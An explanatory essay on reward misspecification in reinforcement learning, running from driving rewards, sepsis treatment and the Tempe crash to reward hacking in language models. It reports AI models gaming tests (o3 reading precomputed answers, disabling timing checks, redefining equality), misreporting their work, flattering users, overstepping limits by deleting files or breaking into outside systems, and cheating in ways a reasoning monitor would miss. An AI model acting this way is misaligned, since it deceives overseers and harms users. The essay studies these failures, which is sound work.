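A parked car gets a reward of 0, so the agent scores higher by driving whenever it crashes less than once per 100 km. It would also accept up to an extra 1% chance of a crash to travel one more kilometer. The reward makes one crash cancel out 100 km of driving, which the designer may never have intended.

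Knox and colleagues calculated how reward functions in published research weigh one outcome against another. They reviewed 19 papers on RL for automated driving and studied 10 of them closely, often by writing to the researchers. For nine of these, they could compare the score of a car that crashes halfway through a trip with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

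Our simple reward passes that test. On a 10 km trip, crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, which is worse than 0. To find out how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability of success, $q$, at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

With values of 0, 10 and −95, this gives 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 95 km and the failed trip adds 5 km, so the answer is again one crash per 100 km.

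None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for those drivers and still be acceptable under the strictest reward. The researchers say that one of the nine, written for a racing video game, shouldn't be held to real-world standards.

These figures don't predict how often the cars would crash. Our car still loses 100 points for every crash, so a skilled agent will avoid crashes whenever it can do so without giving up much other reward. The exchange rate matters when safety conflicts with progress, such as when the car must decide whether to drive in a snowstorm.

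Designers have reason to keep crash penalties small, because an untrained driving agent crashes so often that a large penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers they reviewed clearly used reward shaping, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the center of the lane or steering straight. They studied eight of these thirteen closely, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true goal or explained why the hints were safe, although Ng and colleagues' theorem was already well known. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove well enough. A reward chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and amount of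 training the team used, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it could fail with a larger network.

One alternative is to express everything in money. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at \$11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometer brought a net benefit of \$1, driving would be worthwhile as long as it caused fewer than one death per 11.6 million km. This is still an exchange rate, but regulators and the public could at least see it and object. The designer could also limit the crash rate instead of putting a price on crashes, but would then have to choose the limit and would still need to reward progress, because a parked car would meet any limit.

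The audit covered research papers up to about 2020, so it doesn't show what companies use in their cars today. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards, apart from the manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed. It describes some of these checks as impractical for driving because nobody can work through every situation by hand.

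### Does limited evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

Engineers could treat each of these failures as a mistake to correct. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that corrections will never be enough. They build on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers paid for what an employer can measure will neglect what it can't. The argument has five premises:

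1. The quality of an agent's work has several dimensions. Good code, for example, is both correct and readable.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training would have no effect.
4. The agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. When an agent can combine tools, useful combinations add dimensions of their own, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

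In their model, each dimension $i$ has a true importance $w_i$, and the evaluation gives the measured dimensions a weight $r_i$. The agent acts as if the importance of each dimension were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if measured}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behavior. The unmeasured dimensions lose the largest share of their importance, so the agent puts too little effort into them. The proof uses only the first four premises, plus the assumption that extra effort has diminishing returns.

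Suppose correctness and readability each have a weight of 1, but the evaluation measures only correctness, also with a weight of 1. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is then 50–50. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on correctness and 20% on readability, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99% on correctness, and the loss is about 23%. Some loss is inevitable in this model, but it may be small. Wang and Huang count any such shift of effort as reward hacking, so their result covers slightly neglected code comments as well as cars abandoned on a ramp.

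One objection is that an evaluator could judge the whole result and give it one overall score. Wang and Huang reply that one score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But they define the true goal as a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so an evaluator that scored that sum accurately would give the agent no reason to neglect any quality. The problem comes from leaving qualities out of the score or weighting them wrongly, not from using a single score. Their second premise is very plausible in practice, because evaluators do miss things, but it doesn't follow from feedback being finite.

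They also propose an index, $\tilde{w}_i/w_i$, to predict which qualities an agent will neglect. A value below 1 for a measured quality is supposed to mean that the agent puts too little effort into it, but this isn't reliable. If the evaluation's weight on correctness in the example falls to 0.9, with λ = 0.5, the index for correctness is 0.95, yet the agent still gives correctness 78% of its effort instead of 50%. This happens because the importance of readability has fallen even further, which the index doesn't account for.

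Wang and Huang use the fifth premise to argue that hacking by agents that use tools gets worse without limit unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the number of tool combinations. If 20% of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 dimensions of quality and an agent with 100 has at least 1,090. With one check per tool, coverage falls from 53% to 9%. The claim matters for coding agents, but it assumes that harm grows as coverage falls. If most of the new combinations hardly affect the result, an agent could neglect them without doing much harm.

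Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up quality, and that work on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. They also accept that their argument fails if the evaluation covers everything, as formal verification sometimes can. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would put effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise calls the exploitation of flawed proxies inevitable, but only when the reward compresses a complex goal, nothing limits the optimization, and the evaluation stays the same. Designers can change these conditions by rewarding more detailed aspects of the work, limiting how far training moves the policy from its starting point, or updating the evaluator as the agent learns.

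Designers can also check one randomly chosen quality at a time. If an agent can't predict whether the next check will cover correctness, readability or security, it has a reason to work on all three. Random checks would avoid much of the work of evaluating every quality every time, but someone would still have to think of each quality and design a test for it.

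## What have badly chosen rewards done in language models?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It had tested the new version on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and safety, but had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

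### How did ChatGPT become a flatterer?

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each looked like an improvement.

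Reward changes that each pass a test alone can still fail when combined. Suppose the main reward signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If the designer adds one new signal with 20% of the total weight, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher overall. If the designer adds both at 20% each, the main signal's weight falls to 60% and the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher.

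The trial with real users didn't catch the problem either. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group and measured their thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The group seemed to like the model. But a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was good, and later called this the wrong decision.

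The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has firm evidence of what it changed, what its tests measured and how the model behaved, but it inferred the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" added to the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither of its two public accounts compares the update with an otherwise identical one trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The explanation is still plausible, because Williams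 and colleagues had already produced similar behavior by training a model on simulated ratings of this kind.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would lengthen the horizon through the reward, but it might not be enough, because someone who enjoys constant agreement could stay satisfied for months.

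In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. Rogero (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy group. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train other models, which picked up the habit too. The mentions of goblins were harmless, but a less visible quirk could spread from one model to the next in the same way.

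### Why do coding agents cheat on tests?

An agent can exploit a test suite, even though the pass-or-fail result makes it look like a much safer reward than a thumbs-up. The tests check only a few inputs. If a suite tests a leap-year function on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, a table of those four answers passes, even though it has no answer for 2028. An agent that can edit files may also be able to rewrite the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a checker that scores only the result gives an honest solution and a fake one the same score.

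Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose that 15 of a model's 16 attempts at a task fail honestly and one passes by editing the tests. Once training subtracts the average reward, as described earlier, the cheating attempt gets +0.94 and each honest attempt gets −0.06, so cheating is the only thing the model learns to do more often on that task. If eight of the honest attempts had passed, they and the cheating attempt would each have received +0.44.

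By 2025 such cheating was common enough to interfere with the measurement of AI progress. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated in its tests. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already calculated, then returned it. It also disabled the timing check, so the program appeared to run almost instantly. In another case, o3 redefined "equals" so that any answer matched the right one.

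METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. The model could read RE-Bench's entire scoring program, which may have made the program easier to exploit and put the idea of exploiting it in the model's context. METR thinks it may have missed many cases, because each of its two detection methods missed cheats that the other found.

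o3 understood that its plan to cheat on the graphics-chip task went against the user's intention. When METR showed it the plan and asked whether it followed that intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat barely helped on a different task. There, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. The rate was 70% when the prompt said that scientists would use the code in Alzheimer's research. With only 20 runs for each prompt, these differences could easily be chance.

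METR's tests gave o3 no reward for a high score. METR infers that the model learned to cheat during training, probably in similar environments. That is likely, but outsiders can't check it without access to OpenAI's training runs.

### Is the rate falling?

A year later, cheating had become bad enough to make a key measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. This is unrelated to the planning horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

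The newest models do much better on some tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), gives early results from separate tests that tempt agents with an obvious shortcut.

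| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| peralice | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% |
| peralice | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs. Gray Swan counts more than score tampering as cheating. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

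Blatant cheating on purpose-built tests is therefore probably becoming rarer, at least among the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the figures from METR, Gray Swan and peralice are based on different tasks and definitions, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

Models may also be getting better at recognizing tests. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary coding benchmark, and in some of the runs that looked honest at first, it had misreported the numbers in its own code. The post calls its results very tentative, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model that rarely cheats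 on an obvious test will rarely cheat in real work. METR had raised a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

The rate of cheating also depends on what an agent has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labeled as rejected. The agents weren't being retrained, so seeing an example in the shared record was enough to change their behavior.

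Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Of three comparisons that Rogero reviews, two found that they generally do, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. The third found the opposite.

### Does cheating on code lead to worse behavior?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding, a phenomenon researchers call emergent misalignment. The team first told the model about certain ways to cheat, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on invented articles and blog posts about them. They then trained it with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production environments, where the cheats worked, and ran six tests of unrelated misconduct. According to Rogero, learning to cheat sharply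 increased deception, interference with monitoring, and sabotage of safety research.

Further training on human feedback removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A more successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that it was following instructions even when it cheated. Nobody fully understands why this works. One plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules in general, while cheating with permission teaches it only a trick for passing tests. Rogero adds that later work found gaps in the method, and that Anthropic's researchers recommended combining it with other defenses.

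The researchers used invented documents to teach the model how to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded, so one could object that they arranged the result. But when they tested the model before any RL, they found that the documents alone were not enough to cause misconduct. This suggests that the cause was practicing cheating rather than reading about it.

A replication by the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), weakens that defense. It used four openly available models and about 70,000 invented documents. In two of the models, the documents alone increased misconduct, so some of those models' later misbehavior may have come from what the documents said about cheating.

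For a fairer comparison, the institute's team also trained models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. Most models that had learned about the cheats from their prompts became more likely to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague than the models that couldn't cheat. But the effect was uneven. Among the models trained on documents alone, a version of Olmo 7B scored highest, averaging 12.8% misconduct over the six tests. Of those 12.8 points, 10.8 came from one test, in which it framed a colleague in 65% of runs. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the model framed the colleague in 39% of runs. When they accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, misconduct by the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, went down.

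Golechha and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in one respect, since documents about reward hacking could easily get into a model's training data and may already have done so. That fairly answers the complaint about planted knowledge, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the effect. They conclude that models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned inconsistently.

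They also found a problem with a common safeguard, penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point during RL. With a stronger penalty, models more often worked through a problem honestly in their written reasoning and then submitted a cheat that anyone monitoring the reasoning would have missed.

### How do researchers measure cheating now?

The forms of cheating differ enough that no single detector is likely to find them all. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts them by what the model exploits:

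- surface features that earn approval, such as length or an agreeable tone
- gaps between the answer and the work behind it, such as invented reasoning
- the biases of whoever or whatever does the judging
- the environment itself, including tests, logs and tools

GPT-4o's flattery belongs in the survey's first level and o3's tampering in the last. The levels are more useful as a checklist than as a timeline. The survey presents them as an escalation that comes with more capable models, but o3 could already tamper with a scoring program in METR's 2025 tests, and Gray Swan was still measuring sycophancy in late 2026.

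People and AI judges who read through transcripts can disagree about what counts as cheating. METR ran into this when o3 searched for answer files that didn't exist. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid much of the ambiguity by planting the loopholes themselves. They took text games such as Wordle and gave the agent a simulated file system. In single-player games, the files might contain the solution or the game's source code with a bug in it. In two-player games, the agent might be able to read or alter its opponent's instructions. A program records a hack whenever the agent uses one of the planted loopholes:

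$$h(\text{obs},a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if action } a \text{ triggers the hack}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The hack rate is the share of runs in which this happens at least once. Each run in the main comparison had three games, so a model could have a high hack rate while playing most games without hacking.

Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%. Agents exploited the planted bugs in 34.8% of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the hidden solution in 12.7% and altered the opponent's instructions in 3.8%. A model's rate for one loophole poorly predicted its rates for the others. GLM-5.1 read its opponents' instructions in 60% of runs but opened the hidden solution in 10%, whereas o3 opened the solution in 29.1% and never read the instructions.

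In further tests on five models, cheating generally increased as the games got harder, as expected from the calculation with 16 attempts. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace the models made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. In long runs of Wordle, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

The method reliably shows whether an agent read the hidden solution, but it is less reliable at showing why. It counts any reading as a hack, so it can't distinguish an agent that opens every file out of thoroughness from one looking for answers. It also can't count loopholes that the designers didn't plant. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to realistic coding tasks and tests whether warnings in the prompt also prevent exploits that the warnings don't mention.

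### Can designers train cheating out?

Developers could use a second model to detect cheating and penalize it during training. METR warns that this also rewards any cheating the detector misses, and cites OpenAI's finding that such training can produce cheating that is harder to catch. METR suggests using the detector to find loopholes, then closing them in the scoring program.

Another approach limits how training can change the model. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, noticed that when a model starts to cheat, the main direction in which its parameters are moving changes much more than in honest training. They first trained a model briefly on clean examples and recorded the $K$ main directions of change. During RL they allowed only updates along those directions:

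$$G^{\parallel} = U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

Here $G$ is the update that ordinary RL would make to a block of parameters, the columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the stronger ones. The formula removes any part of $G$ that lies outside the trusted directions.

They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt. With ordinary RL, the model exploited the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. Its true score, measured with the loophole removed, peaked at 0.505 and had fallen to zero after two passes through the training data. With five trusted directions, the true score was still 0.529 at that point.

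With one trusted direction, the model didn't reach the same level of cheating in 400 steps, but the restriction also limits how much it can learn. With five or ten directions, it learned slightly more but avoided cheating for only about 200 steps. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers only one small model and one kind of loophole. The method also needs clean examples that already point in the right direction, which developers may not have for the hardest tasks, where the incentive to cheat is strongest.

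### Which of these cases did real harm?

The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of a reward problem that reached the public. OpenAI acknowledged risks of emotional dependence and harm to mental health, but its accounts don't measure how many people the model harmed or how badly. Users' reports are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labeled 217 of them reward hacking and 45 test tampering, and rated 121 of the 3,607 severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many people used the agents without trouble.

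Degraded work is better documented. Rogero cites a study by the research organization Transluce, which examined real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions severe. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes research agents trained on a reward for correctly formatted searches and right answers. Some learned to run searches and ignore the results. Changing the search results did not change their reasoning or answers, so the cited sources would have misled a reader who trusted them about where the answers came from.

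Most of the evidence about o3's tampering, Gray Swan's scenarios and the spread of misconduct comes from tests that could not harm anyone outside them. In 2026, however, tests of models did affect outside companies. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get answers to the tests they were taking. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

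Bad rewards may have contributed to the Claude incidents, but Anthropic couldn't trace the incidents to any single cause in training. It found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Similar reasoning appeared in RL training but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it. When Anthropic later recreated the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

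## What is lost when a designer leaves information out?

An agent with a well-chosen reward can still do harm if its information is wrong or incomplete. For example, the Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems had been falsely told that they had no internet access. Designers often limit an agent's information on purpose by leaving states, observations or actions out of the specification, which Gilbert and colleagues call pruning information.

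### Why designers prune

Each extra detail multiplies the number of situations an agent has to learn about. A driving agent that tracks ten yes-or-no facts about the road has 1,024 possible states, and one that tracks twenty has 1,048,576. Trying each of two actions 50 times in every state would take about 100,000 trials in the first case and 105 million in the second. Neural networks need far fewer trials because they treat similar states alike, but extra inputs still tend to require more data and computing time.

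Gilbert and colleagues compare two self-driving cars. One tracks the eyes of pedestrians at the curb to predict who is about to cross, and the other keeps a standard distance from everyone. They consider the second many orders of magnitude easier to train. Leaving information out can also make a system more reliable. Two kinds of sensor may deliver data at slightly different times or give conflicting readings of what is ahead, and a car with only one kind avoids both problems.

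### Two situations that look the same

The cost appears when two situations need different actions but give the agent the same observation. Suppose a car reaches a crossing where a pedestrian it can't observe is present 10% of the time. Going earns 1 if the road is clear and −5 if it isn't, and waiting earns 0. On average, going earns

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$$

The best blind policy is therefore to go every time, which hits someone at one crossing in ten. If the designer raises the penalty to −20, going earns −1.1 on average, so the best blind policy is to wait forever. The best policy switches from going to waiting at a penalty of −9. No penalty makes the blind car do what the designer wants, which is to go when the road is clear and wait when it isn't. If the car had the missing observation, it would do this and earn 0.9 on average under either penalty.

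If the pedestrian is present with probability $p$ and the penalty is $c$, blindness costs the agent

$$\min(1-p,\; pc)$$

per crossing, which is 0.5 with the smaller penalty and 0.9 with the larger one.

More training can't recover this loss. The agent that always goes already earns as much as any policy could with its observations, so its training records look like those of a successful agent. A designer could find the gap by training a second agent in simulation with the extra observation and comparing their scores. The list of actions matters too. If the car could creep forward, for a penalty of 0.1, to look around the parked van that hides the pedestrian, it would earn 0.8. A designer who left "creep" off the list would rule out this remedy.

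### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

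| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
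| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman walking across the road, but the software discarded the information it needed to predict her movement. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position doesn't show whether an object is moving, so after each change the software couldn't distinguish her from something standing still in the next lane.

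Uber's engineers had also not accounted for jaywalkers. The software assigned a likely goal to most kinds of road user, but not to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's measured speed to predict that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The missing history probably mattered. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 48 meters away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 meters within the braking limits Uber had set. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car had about 22 meters left and needed about 40 to stop.

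Uber had also limited the car's actions. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding, to avoid braking violently after false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

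The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Its account of the software includes classification and path prediction but no RL. The crash is still strong evidence about pruning, because an RL agent given the same labels and positions would have lacked the same information. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

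### Driving by camera alone

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving its driver-assistance software from cameras and radar to cameras alone, which removed the information radar had provided. Gilbert and colleagues classify this as an example from supervised learning, not RL. They object that Tesla published no account of how this affected safety, costs or behavior such as following distance, so outsiders couldn't judge the change.

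In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began investigating low-visibility crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that requires a human driver to supervise it. NHTSA moved the case to a more serious stage on March 18, 2026. Its notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either didn't detect that glare or airborne particles had impaired its cameras, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact.

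The defect NHTSA alleges is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn about it, not the lack of radar. This matters because an agent that knows its observation is poor can do much better than one that doesn't. In the crossing example, suppose visibility is bad 20% of the time, and the chance of an unseen pedestrian is 42% at those times and 2% otherwise, which still averages 10%. With the penalty of 5, an agent that knows only whether visibility is bad waits when it is bad and goes otherwise. It earns 0.70 per crossing, compared with 0.40 for the blind agent and 0.90 for one that sees every pedestrian.

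Tesla has since updated its software for detecting poor visibility. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time, according to Tesla's own analysis. NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data and labeling may have led to undercounting.

In a letter dated July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for its tests in fog, smoke and glare, and for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of these crashes. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) reported that the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and that Tesla had until August 12 to respond. This stage is the last before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall, and as of early December 2026 it appeared to have done neither.

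### A sepsis doctor with a four-hour clock

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, used RL to learn how to treat sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It learned from hospital records, without experimenting on patients. At each step it recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

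The team left out much of the detail in the records. They divided time into four-hour steps, sorted patients into 750 groups using 48 recorded variables, and allowed five levels of each of two treatments, giving 25 combinations. They had good reason to simplify, because their training database held about 17,000 admissions with at most about 18 steps each. That gives an average of at most about 16 examples for each pairing of a patient group with a treatment combination. With ten times as many groups, the average would have been less than two.

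Averaging a patient's measurements over four-hour steps can hide an emergency. Suppose one patient's blood pressure stays at 65 for four hours while another's falls steadily from 80 to 50. Both average 65, so if their other measurements match, the system puts them in the same group and recommends the same doses. A doctor at the bedside would treat the second patient much more urgently and could change the dose within minutes.

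Unrecorded variables can do more damage, because they can make a good treatment look harmful. Suppose half of the patients in one group look very ill to the doctor, but the database doesn't record this. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50% for these patients and from 10% to 8% for the others. Doctors treat 90% of the patients who look very ill and 10% of the rest. In the records, 45.8% of treated patients die, compared with 15% of untreated patients. An agent that learned from these records would withhold the treatment, even though it lowers the risk of death for both sets of patients.

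This example illustrates the danger, not what the AI Clinician learned. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended. The recommendations may have been good, or doctors may have departed from them mainly when they saw something alarming that wasn't in the system's data.

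In 2019 guidelines, Omer Gottesman and colleagues advised readers of such studies to ask whether the system had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions and how much of the data is relevant to the new policy. If doctors agreed with the system half the time at each step, only one patient in 262,144 would have received its recommended treatment for all 18 steps. Hourly steps would hide fewer emergencies, but there would be more steps, so far fewer patients would have received the recommended treatment throughout.

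MingYu Lu and colleagues tested a related sepsis system in 2020 and found that its policy could change significantly with the choice of input variables, the length of the time step, the reward or even the random seed. Doctors should be wary of advice that depends on an engineer's choice of time step. However, in 2022, Paul Festor and colleagues, including some of the AI Clinician's creators, defined four kinds of hazardous decision and found that the AI Clinician recommended three of them less often than doctors had made them. These studies all relied on past records, so they don't show whether the system would harm or help patients if doctors followed it.

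### Agents that lose their instructions

A language-model agent can discard some of its own information while it works. When a long task has nearly filled the context window, the software running the agent has the model write a summary, deletes the rest, and continues from the summary. Engineers call this context compaction. The agent loses anything the summary omits unless it can find that information elsewhere.

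*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what such summaries omit. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program without using the internet, copying the original or submitting work derived from it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the request for a summary explicitly asked the model to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

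Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions on what to build, but about 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions on what to build by reading the files it has already written, but a request to leave the payment system alone may exist only in the conversation.

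Test scores gave little warning of the problem. Only two of the models with million-token windows compacted often enough to judge, and compacting earlier or later made no clear difference to their scores. Lost rules don't explain all the misconduct in these runs, because cheating on the rebuilding task began before the first compaction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Chen gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was in view, but they broke the rules in 30% of runs after their context was compacted into a summary. Chen tightly limited the length of the summaries, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use.

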